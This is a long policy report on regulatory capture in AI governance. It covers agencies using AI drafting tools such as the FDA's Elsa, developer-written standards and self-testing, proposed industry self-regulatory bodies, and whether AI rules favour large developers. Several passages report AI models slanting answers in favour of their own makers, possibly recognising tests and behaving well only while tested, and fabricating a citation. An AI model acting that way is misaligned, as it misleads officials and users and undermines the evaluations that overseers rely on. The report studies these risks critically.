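*How much more favourably each company's models discussed its own bad news. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else.*

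The evidence of favouritism is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. The most lopsided answer from DeepSeek's newest model concerned regulation. The researchers gave the model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, adding that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." A neutral person might well say the same about a rival's unproven accusation, so this answer proves little by itself, and the evidence of favouritism comes from the averages.

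Finke and Casper could not tell why the four companies' models behaved this way. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the behavior might be a by-product of training on text by its own employees. A model might also have developed the goal without anyone at the company encouraging it. In its published guidance, Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about actions that would harm the company's reputation, but also not to put Anthropic's interests first when deciding how to help users. The cause affects whether a resulting slant in a rule could count as capture only under the stricter definition, which requires intent by the industry.

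For all four companies, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. Developers may be getting better at removing the bias, but the newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, makers and chief executives. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to forecast how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied the company tagged in a social media post on the subject. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. Two of OpenAI's models showed no such effect, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about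 3.9% lower when the post tagged its maker, Google.

These results are somewhat reassuring about Gemini, the model that the Transportation Department and the FDA chose. They are weaker evidence about regulation in general, because none of the three experiments asked a model to draft a rule. Unlike a news story, a draft rule on crash reports usually would not name the model's maker, so it might never trigger whatever makes the model protective. But rule-writing also offers many chances to leave something out, and the experiments were not designed to measure such omissions.

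A small slant would also be hard for an agency to notice. For example, a drafting tool might repeatedly have to choose between a stricter and a laxer option, both defensible. A neutral tool would pick the laxer option half the time, and a slanted tool might pick it 55% of the time. Over 100 choices, the slanted tool would be expected to pick the laxer option 55 times, but a neutral tool would pick it at least that often by chance nearly one time in five. Over 400 choices, the slanted tool's expected total would be 220, which a neutral tool would reach only about one time in forty. An agency that finalises a few dozen rules a year might wait a long time for that much evidence, and it would still need to know how a neutral tool would have chosen.

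### How far officials defer to AI output

A slant in an AI tool's draft affects the rules only if officials leave it in. Finke and Casper cite research in which AI models persuaded people more effectively than human experts who had an incentive to succeed. But an official checking a draft may be more careful than a member of the public in a conversation.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, they compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. Participants, including the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, did not defer more to the algorithm. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that officials had used to look for benefit fraud, which may have made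 them warier. A prediction is also easier to question than ten pages of fluent legal text, so the result may not apply to AI drafting tools.

The FDA's experience provides some less formal evidence. In June 2025 the agency launched Elsa, a staff assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review plans for clinical trials. In one early mistake, reported by RAPS (2025), a publication for regulatory professionals, Elsa named the previous commissioner when officials asked who ran the FDA. One reviewer told NOTUS, in *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, that Elsa had quoted an FDA guidance document that did not exist. The quotation was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document.

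Those colleagues did what officials should do, and the reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies when the letters cite guidance. But a made-up citation is relatively easy to catch because anyone can look it up. It is harder to notice that a summary has left out the one trial with a worrying result, because nothing in the summary points to the missing trial.

The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and output. Thorough checking would use up some of the time the tool saves. RAPS quotes a claim that a task now takes six minutes instead of the two to three days it used to take a scientific reviewer. If the task involved reading long documents, the reviewer could hardly have read them in that time.

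DRCF (2026), a review by Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, describes how the forum's four members check their own AI tools. The members regulate competition, financial services, data protection and communications, and all four have given their staff AI software. Several have developed tests that pass or fail a model by comparing its answers with reference answers on accuracy, style and substance. One regulator makes its model draw on approved documents, which reduces fabricated answers but does not eliminate them. The financial regulator tried using models to find websites that make it hard to cancel a subscription. It found that the models sometimes misread the pages and that human review remained essential.

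These tests are better at catching errors than slant. A reference answer reveals a wrong date, but it helps less when several answers are defensible. According to the DRCF, the tests work best when the requirements are easy to state. The review does not name the regulators' AI suppliers, so the public cannot tell from it whether any of the four regulators uses a model from a company it oversees. This is a real possibility because data protection law applies to AI developers when they handle personal data.

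The same review contains good evidence that AI tools can make a regulator tougher. The competition authority built an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would and records each step, including fees that appear only at the end. The DRCF credits this investment with the investigations the authority has since opened into eight businesses and the advisory letters it has sent to 100 others. If the authority could not check so many websites by hand, it now depends on AI for part of its enforcement. Consumers are probably better off as a result.

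### Confidential files and staff skill

In its first months, Elsa could not read the FDA's files. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS said this limited what the tool could do, and that the agency did not want Anthropic's engineers to see the files. Anthropic's staff also lacked the security clearances to work inside the agency. Robert Califf, the previous commissioner, thought an agency could miss the best methods if it kept its distance from technology companies, but risked conflicts of interest if it worked closely with them.

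By May 2026 the FDA had merged more than 40 collections of data and systems into a single platform, HALO, and had begun connecting it to Elsa. "Elsa sits on top of our data," the agency's chief AI officer said in the FDA announcement. Elsa now ran on Google's cloud. The FDA said the tool did not train on staff's inputs or on anything regulated companies had submitted. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that officials also said HALO kept each centre's data separate.

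A supplier that promises not to train on a regulator's data could still benefit from it in other ways. Google probably has little use for another company's drug trial results, but an AI regulator's files would be more tempting. If the European AI Office analysed one developer's unreleased test results with a rival's model, the rival might learn trade secrets unless the office could keep the rival's engineers from seeing the data. If the office used a supplier's model to investigate that supplier, its questions could reveal which flaw it was looking for. These risks are hypothetical. The FDA staff who criticised Elsa complained about its errors and limits, and did not report a leak to its supplier.

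There is just as little evidence on whether reviewers lose skill by using AI tools. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may read less of the primary evidence and gradually get worse at judging it, but does not measure this effect. The FDA could measure it by giving reviewers an old application with a known flaw, taking away their AI tools for a day, and comparing the results of heavy and light users over several years.

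AI use is widespread enough for the question to matter. By December 2025, more than 70% of the FDA's staff had chosen to use Elsa, according to the agency's own figures. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that over 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools. Neither figure shows how often people used the tools or for what. Officials said in May that AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule it out in future.

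A staff shortage could have a larger effect than any decline in skill. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). Several people in charge of its AI work had also left by July: the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. A former FDA official who had worked on AI policy said it was unclear who now led the effort (Bilodeau, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026). With fewer people to check the AI tools' output, the agency may have to accept more of it on trust.

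### From Claude to Gemini

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump accused it of trying to strong-arm the government. The following Monday the health department, which includes the FDA, cut off its employees' direct access to Claude but kept ChatGPT and Gemini available, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. Claude stayed available inside the FDA's Elsa tool a little longer, but FDA staff learned from a banner on an internal website that Gemini would become Elsa's primary model.

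One anonymous FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful of the agency's AI tools and that there was "no substitute" for it in serious scientific work. The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee expected the switch away from Claude to "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This was one person's prediction as the switch began, and testing it would require comparing reviews that staff carried out with each model.

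Lawyers for drug companies worried about applications already under review. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, warned that if the FDA assessed part of an application with Claude and part with Gemini, its records might contain conflicting analyses. A company could then use the conflict to challenge the FDA's decision in court.

The FDA kept expanding its use of AI after the change. Just over two months after the directive, it released a new version of Elsa that could generate documents, draw charts and run custom agents. Elsa had run on Amazon's government cloud at its launch, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). Google now supplied both the model and the computers, which had previously come from two separate companies.

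On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the directive, and the GSA, the government's purchasing agency, made Anthropic's products available to agencies again. TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* reports that health department employees got back both Claude and their old conversations. In August Lin ruled that the ban was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). These rulings allowed the FDA to use Claude but did not require it to. Athni, writing two months after the first ruling, describes Elsa's move to Gemini but mentions no move back.

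The Defense Department won a separate case in September, when an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to let the department keep treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from its work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

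The two courts disagreed about whether the Defense Department had reason to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse some national security tasks. The majority in Washington thought the fear was reasonable. Lin pointed out that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newest model in sensitive settings, which they were unlikely to do if they expected sabotage. Neither ruling found that Anthropic had changed a model to thwart an agency. But any regulator with an outside supplier might face this danger, because the supplier controls updates to its model and an agency that cannot test each new version may not notice a change.

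Elsa's history suggests that a supplier with close competitors has limited leverage over an agency. The FDA began replacing Anthropic within days, although it did so under pressure from the government, whereas in regulatory capture the pressure comes from companies. But the FDA replaced one frontier developer with another. In 2025 a health department spokesperson had called the agency's earlier attempts at in-house models a "failure", so the FDA could do without Anthropic more easily than without frontier developers as a group. Switching suppliers protects a regulator from one company's demands, but not from an interest that all the suppliers share, such as avoiding a strict law on AI.

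A regulator can also lose its tools in a dispute unrelated to its work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company said this forced it to withdraw them from all users, Newsday reports. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, but until then a British regulator that relied on either model would have had to work without it.

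## Letting developers write standards and test their own systems

A regulator delegates when it hands the judgement, the test or the drafting itself to a developer, whereas an official who drafts a rule with a developer's chatbot can still rewrite the draft. In Dessein's model, delegation can be the better choice when the company knows much more than the regulator and wants nearly the same thing. But the regulator becomes dependent once it can no longer take the task back.

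### From a legal goal to a test result

Laws on AI usually state a goal and leave the details to others. Suppose a law says that a model must not give serious help to anyone making a biological weapon. Somebody has to turn that into a standard, such as a score of no more than 20% on a set of 200 laboratory questions. Somebody then runs the test, and somebody else may check the work.

A developer can weaken a test for dangerous knowledge without any change to the wording of the law. If it writes the standard, it can pick questions so obscure that its model is bound to fail them. If it runs the test, it can ask each question only once, in the wording its model is most likely to refuse. If it hires the checker, it can avoid the strict ones.

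| Rules | Who says what is good enough | Who tests | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Independent experts, in a code of practice | The developer, with outside evaluators for some models | The AI Office |
| EU, high-risk uses | Standards committees | Mostly the provider | National authorities |
| California | The developer, in its safety framework | The developer | The attorney general, who can sue |
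| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer, in its safety framework | The developer | An independent auditor, every year |

*Who turns the law's goal into a result under four sets of rules.*

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. The code of practice provides that detail. Developers can rely on an approved code until formal standards are ready, while those that don't sign must show the Commission another way of complying, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is the easiest way to comply with the Act.

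The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, not companies, to lead the drafting. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text in July. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, academics and member states. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the final text.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the headcount hid unequal access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants sent written comments and voted online for the questions they wanted answered. The Act allows for some of this difference, since it lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society and academics the lesser role of supporting the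 process. The workshops were also useful because only a developer can say whether a proposed test would work on its unreleased models.

One change between drafts shows how hard it is to prove influence. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of a top model had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider. The compulsory list kept weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is close to what developers' own safety frameworks cover. A shorter list also means less work for developers. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and less advanced software, such as a recruitment program, can also discriminate. The experts therefore had a legal reason for the change, whether or not lobbying contributed to it.

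The final code asks for outside evaluators, which a developer that wanted to do its own evaluations would be unlikely to choose. But it exempts developers that could not find a qualified evaluator after looking for one, and those whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act. Its objection is some evidence against the view that developers wrote the code to suit themselves, though companies also complain about rules that are laxer than the public interest requires.

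CircleID describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who compared the code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They conclude that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the rules, because these companies carry out the risk assessments and own much of the infrastructure. The study is an interpretation of documents, and it establishes that developers have a formal role but not that the role has made the rules worse.

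Any weakening may come later, in a task force of signatories chaired by the AI Office and meant to keep implementation consistent. If its members agreed that a week was enough time for an outside evaluation, people reading the code would not know.

### Standards committees

For high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU relies on technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to comply with the law. National standards bodies send the experts who write these standards. The experts' employers generally pay for their time, and a university or charity can seldom spare someone for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found in its report *Bias Baked In* that more than half the members of the joint committee on AI came from companies or consultancies.

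The number of corporate representatives on the committee doesn't by itself establish capture, because the engineers who build AI systems know a great deal about how those systems fail. But the committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, which weakens the common argument for delegation that private drafting is fast.

### A company's own promises as law

California took another approach with SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators didn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a judgement they were badly placed to make. The law also turned promises that companies could once drop quietly into legal duties.

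It also gives a developer a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework says "we will not release a model that helps novices complete two of ten listed laboratory tasks" would clearly break that promise by releasing such a model. If the framework instead says "we will take appropriate measures if risks become unacceptable", it is difficult to say what would count as breaking it. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

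Publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness to some extent, since journalists and rivals can compare them. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no minimum standard that a framework has to meet.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would pass the developer described above, whose framework is vague. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays also has a reason to be lenient, since the developer decides whether to hire them again.

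### What the aviation regulator did not learn about the 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees would do this, under FAA oversight. They approved much of the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

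Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. In Boeing's early safety analysis, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not. Because the FAA had delegated approval of the safety analysis to Boeing, the change did not automatically send the analysis back to an FAA engineer.

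In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. They also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The clearest deception, however, concerned a decision the FAA had kept for itself. An FAA group decides how much training pilots need for a new model. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required them. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. Even an agency that takes back every decision can be misled in the same way if it still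 gets its facts from the manufacturer.

Less than a month before the first crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also review the assumptions behind novel critical features before it delegates approval of those features.

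Congress left delegation in place, and the FAA has since adjusted how much it delegates to Boeing. In 2019 the agency took over the final sign-off on each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do the sign-off again in alternate weeks. An agency can take back this work only if it still employs people who know how to inspect a plane.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank supervisors let large banks measure the risk of their own loans. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks prefer to hold less capital because it costs more than borrowing. Under the old rules, every ordinary business loan required the same percentage of capital. To make riskier loans require more, an international agreement known as Basel II let large banks calculate the amount with their own statistical models,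 once supervisors had approved the models.

A small change in a model's output can substantially reduce the capital a bank needs. By Basel's illustrative figures, a bank that puts a large firm's yearly chance of default at 1.5% needs about €8.4 million of capital for a €100 million loan. If it puts the chance at 0.5%, it needs about €5.6 million, a third less. A supervisor can't tell from one loan which estimate was right, because the firm probably won't default either way.

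Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested what German banks did with this freedom in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. The banks started using the models in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages, so for some years the same bank held some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. This let the researchers compare the two groups and check the estimates against later defaults.

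The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, even though the banks held less capital against them. The 2008 crisis doesn't explain this well, because it hit both groups of loans. Honest error doesn't fit well either, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. Underreporting of risk was worse at banks with more to gain from it.

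Supervisors had approved these models, and a reviewer could have defended each one at the time. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, agreed on a floor that stops a bank's models from lowering its total capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would require. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by biasing its estimates, even if supervisors don't detect the bias.

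Like the banks, an AI developer that reports its model's chance of helping with a bioweapon is reporting a number that determines its own costs. But Germany had thousands of defaults to compare with the banks' estimates. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, the year will most likely pass without one, which would do little to reveal the error.

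### The case for delegation

A regulator that did all the work itself would have to write tests for models it has barely seen. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI or judging whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. If he is right, keeping the work in government would produce worse tests than delegating it to developers.

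Rules can also be out of date by the time they arrive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found that further training after the main run could make models much better at reasoning, and many of the thresholds would not have covered the resulting models. A private body can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. According to Lawfare, minor changes to such a body's rules in American finance take effect on publication, and the regulator has 60 days to reverse them. A full rewrite often takes a few months.

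An industry-funded body could also afford good AI engineers, who each cost roughly $1 million a year by Thomas's estimate in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same hiring freedom and quick procedures, but it never does, whereas it has repeatedly set up industry bodies that have both.

### Proposals for a self-regulatory body

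The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbroking firms pay for FINRA, which writes rules for them and can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading labs would fund a body that would decide which models count as frontier models and test them. Independent experts would sit on the board. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and the tests could become compulsory once they had proved effective.

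Accounts of the plan differ on how long before release developers would submit a model. Kahn says at least 30 days. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says up to 30 days, which, like President Trump's June order, sets no minimum.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency modeled on the FAA, able to block a model's release from its first day, over self-regulation, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything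 more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies reportedly call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support third-party testing, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should keep their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. If it did all of this, developers would have a role in every step between the law's goal and the final check. Whether the body would run tests itself was still undecided in September.

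The planned Standards Authority would be like FINRA without the SEC. That matters because the SEC can strike out, add to or rewrite FINRA's rules. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs at first wanted federal oversight, so they aren't solely to blame for its absence. Two of the people who helped stop the draft order run companies with their own reasons to dislike new rules.

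FINRA has had trouble policing brokerages even though it has a supervisor. Kahn reports that it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but used it on none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 that it thought qualified. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

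Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, draws on finance to argue in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The evidence from German banks supports his first point, since their models did the most damage where nothing else limited the result.

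Thomas thinks good design can address much of this. He would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry). Funding would come from a levy on computing power, so no developer could threaten to stop paying. A public supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also set a deadline for a new rule and write the rule itself if the industry's version fell short. He would also let the supervisor define a frontier developer, because incumbents would have an incentive to choose a definition that suits them.

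The history of American securities regulation suggests that such a supervisor would gain power over time. A Cato Institute essay on AI governance recounts that in 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, and federal officials now approve or review much of what the private bodies do. The essay treats this partly as a warning, because each layer of approval reduces the speed that justified self-regulation. The stronger federal oversight is fairly good news for anyone worried about capture, although it took 41 years to arrive.

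The Cato essay favours several specialised bodies, one for cyber risks and another for biological ones, each answering to an agency that already knows the subject. Ball also wants several bodies, but developers could choose whether to submit to a government-authorised private body in return for protection from some lawsuits over what users do with their models. Competition might produce better tests, but a developer with a choice of examiners may prefer the most lenient. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the Cato essay proposes a federal minimum standard for all private bodies.

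### Where delegation has worked

Self-regulation has rarely succeeded in technology, according to INSEAD Knowledge, which names Japanese video games as a possible exception. The best-known success elsewhere is in American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant and grades it. A bad grade raises the plant's insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because another serious accident anywhere could have shut them all down.

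Even so, the institute needed the government. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute's criticism, put directly to the company's board, helped force out its top managers only after that shutdown.

AI developers also depend on each other's safety, since a disaster caused by one model could bring harsh rules for all of them. But the electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies, so they could show a competitor's engineers around without losing customers, while frontier developers guard their methods from one another. Thomas thinks rivalry would help enforcement because each developer would want the others inspected, but it might equally lead them to agree on a test they would all pass.

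Aviation fits the same pattern. Between early 2009 and January 2025, when manufacturers' employees were approving a large share of American aircraft designs, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. Many things besides certification kept those flights safe. But investigators can reconstruct a crash from the recorders and the wreckage, so a manufacturer that skews a test in its favor runs a real risk of being caught.

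AI regulators would have to create that risk themselves, by repeating some of the developers' tests. Suppose a developer gains €20 million by distorting a result, and the regulator repeats one test in ten, chosen at random. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the fine has to exceed €200 million if a repeat always exposes the distortion, or €400 million if it does so only half the time. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be €900 million for a developer with sales of €30 billion, so the law already allows a large enough penalty. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to repeat the tests without borrowing the developer's engineers.

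## Whether AI rules favour the largest developers

A developer that helps write a safety test could make it too easy to pass, or too expensive for a smaller rival to run. Critics accuse AI companies of both. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, says Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it could easily follow. In October, two months after he repeated this accusation, AI safety advocates complained that a bill Anthropic had drafted was so weak that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

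### Strict rules that rivals cannot afford

Some of the cost of following a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. If a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, ten of them working on compliance cost $10 million. That is 20% of revenue for a startup with $50 million in sales and 2% for a company with $500 million. For Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion a year in revenue in August 2026, it is about 0.015%. A large developer could therefore gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more.

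Axios similarly argues that startups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder to get through than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the necessary lawyers, security teams and government contacts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could enter the market.

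Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Kahn accepts that large companies comply more cheaply, but doubts that this is a decisive argument against regulation. Kahn argues that restaurant chains also find hygiene rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

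### Whom the state laws exempt

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties, including the safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The other developers it covers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only of large frontier developers.

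These laws give little support to Sacks's charge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported all three, but they put the heaviest burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The startup with $50 million in sales pays nothing for a safety framework. The exemption may even be too generous, because it depends on revenue. A new company with billions from investors and almost no customers could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework.

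Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or alter the models. SB 53 doesn't exempt these developers, but its duties consist largely of disclosure, which they can manage as well as anyone else. They could not comply with a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model, because they don't control the copies other people run.

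Amodei has told senators that open-source AI is "going down a very dangerous path", according to the Washington Examiner. By August 2026 he said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, which is a safety reason to check them more strictly beforehand. A rule that is stricter for open-weight developers could therefore benefit the public, those developers' competitors, or both.

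### How a rule for large firms could become a barrier

A law that spares newcomers and burdens incumbents is weak evidence of a barrier to entry, but it could become one as the market changes. At about $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million. If the hourly price fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $23 million after five years, and far more companies could afford it. Only the revenue threshold would then exempt small developers from the main duties. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but these take effect only if legislators adopt them.

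Customers could also extend a rule to developers it does not legally cover. If hospitals and banks began to buy only from developers with an audited safety framework, a startup would need one to sell to them, whatever its revenue.

A power to block a model's release is more likely to create a barrier to new developers than a duty to publish documents. Amodei's June essay proposes mandatory testing for models above a computing threshold, and its summary of the proposal mentions no exemption for companies with low revenue. For a startup that spends $30 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model passes, a two-month wait for a tester would cost $60 million and might lead to bankruptcy. An established developer could keep selling its previous model during the same wait.

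Amodei compares AI with aviation, where passengers would hardly want small aircraft makers to be exempt from testing. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm to victims is the same whatever the revenue of the company that trained it. A test with no exemption for small developers may therefore be right even though it keeps some competitors out. A regulator worried about capture could look first at whether developers can be tested without a long wait and whether the test is no longer than necessary.

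### Lobbying, elections and state laws

Large developers and their executives have funded both sides of the debate over AI rules, so their campaign spending only partly supports the opposite charge, that they use their money to keep rules weak. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light and uniform national rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to state elections, and Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safety rules. Counting Leading the Future and Meta together, the money for light regulation was more than nine times the money for stricter rules.

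Lobbying disclosures are harder to interpret. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, but Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. These figures also don't show whether the companies got the policies they lobbied for.

New York's law became weaker after legislators passed it. The June 2025 bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with the governor, the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, so corrosive capture is a plausible explanation. But the change also brought the fine into line with California's, which a governor might want even without lobbying.

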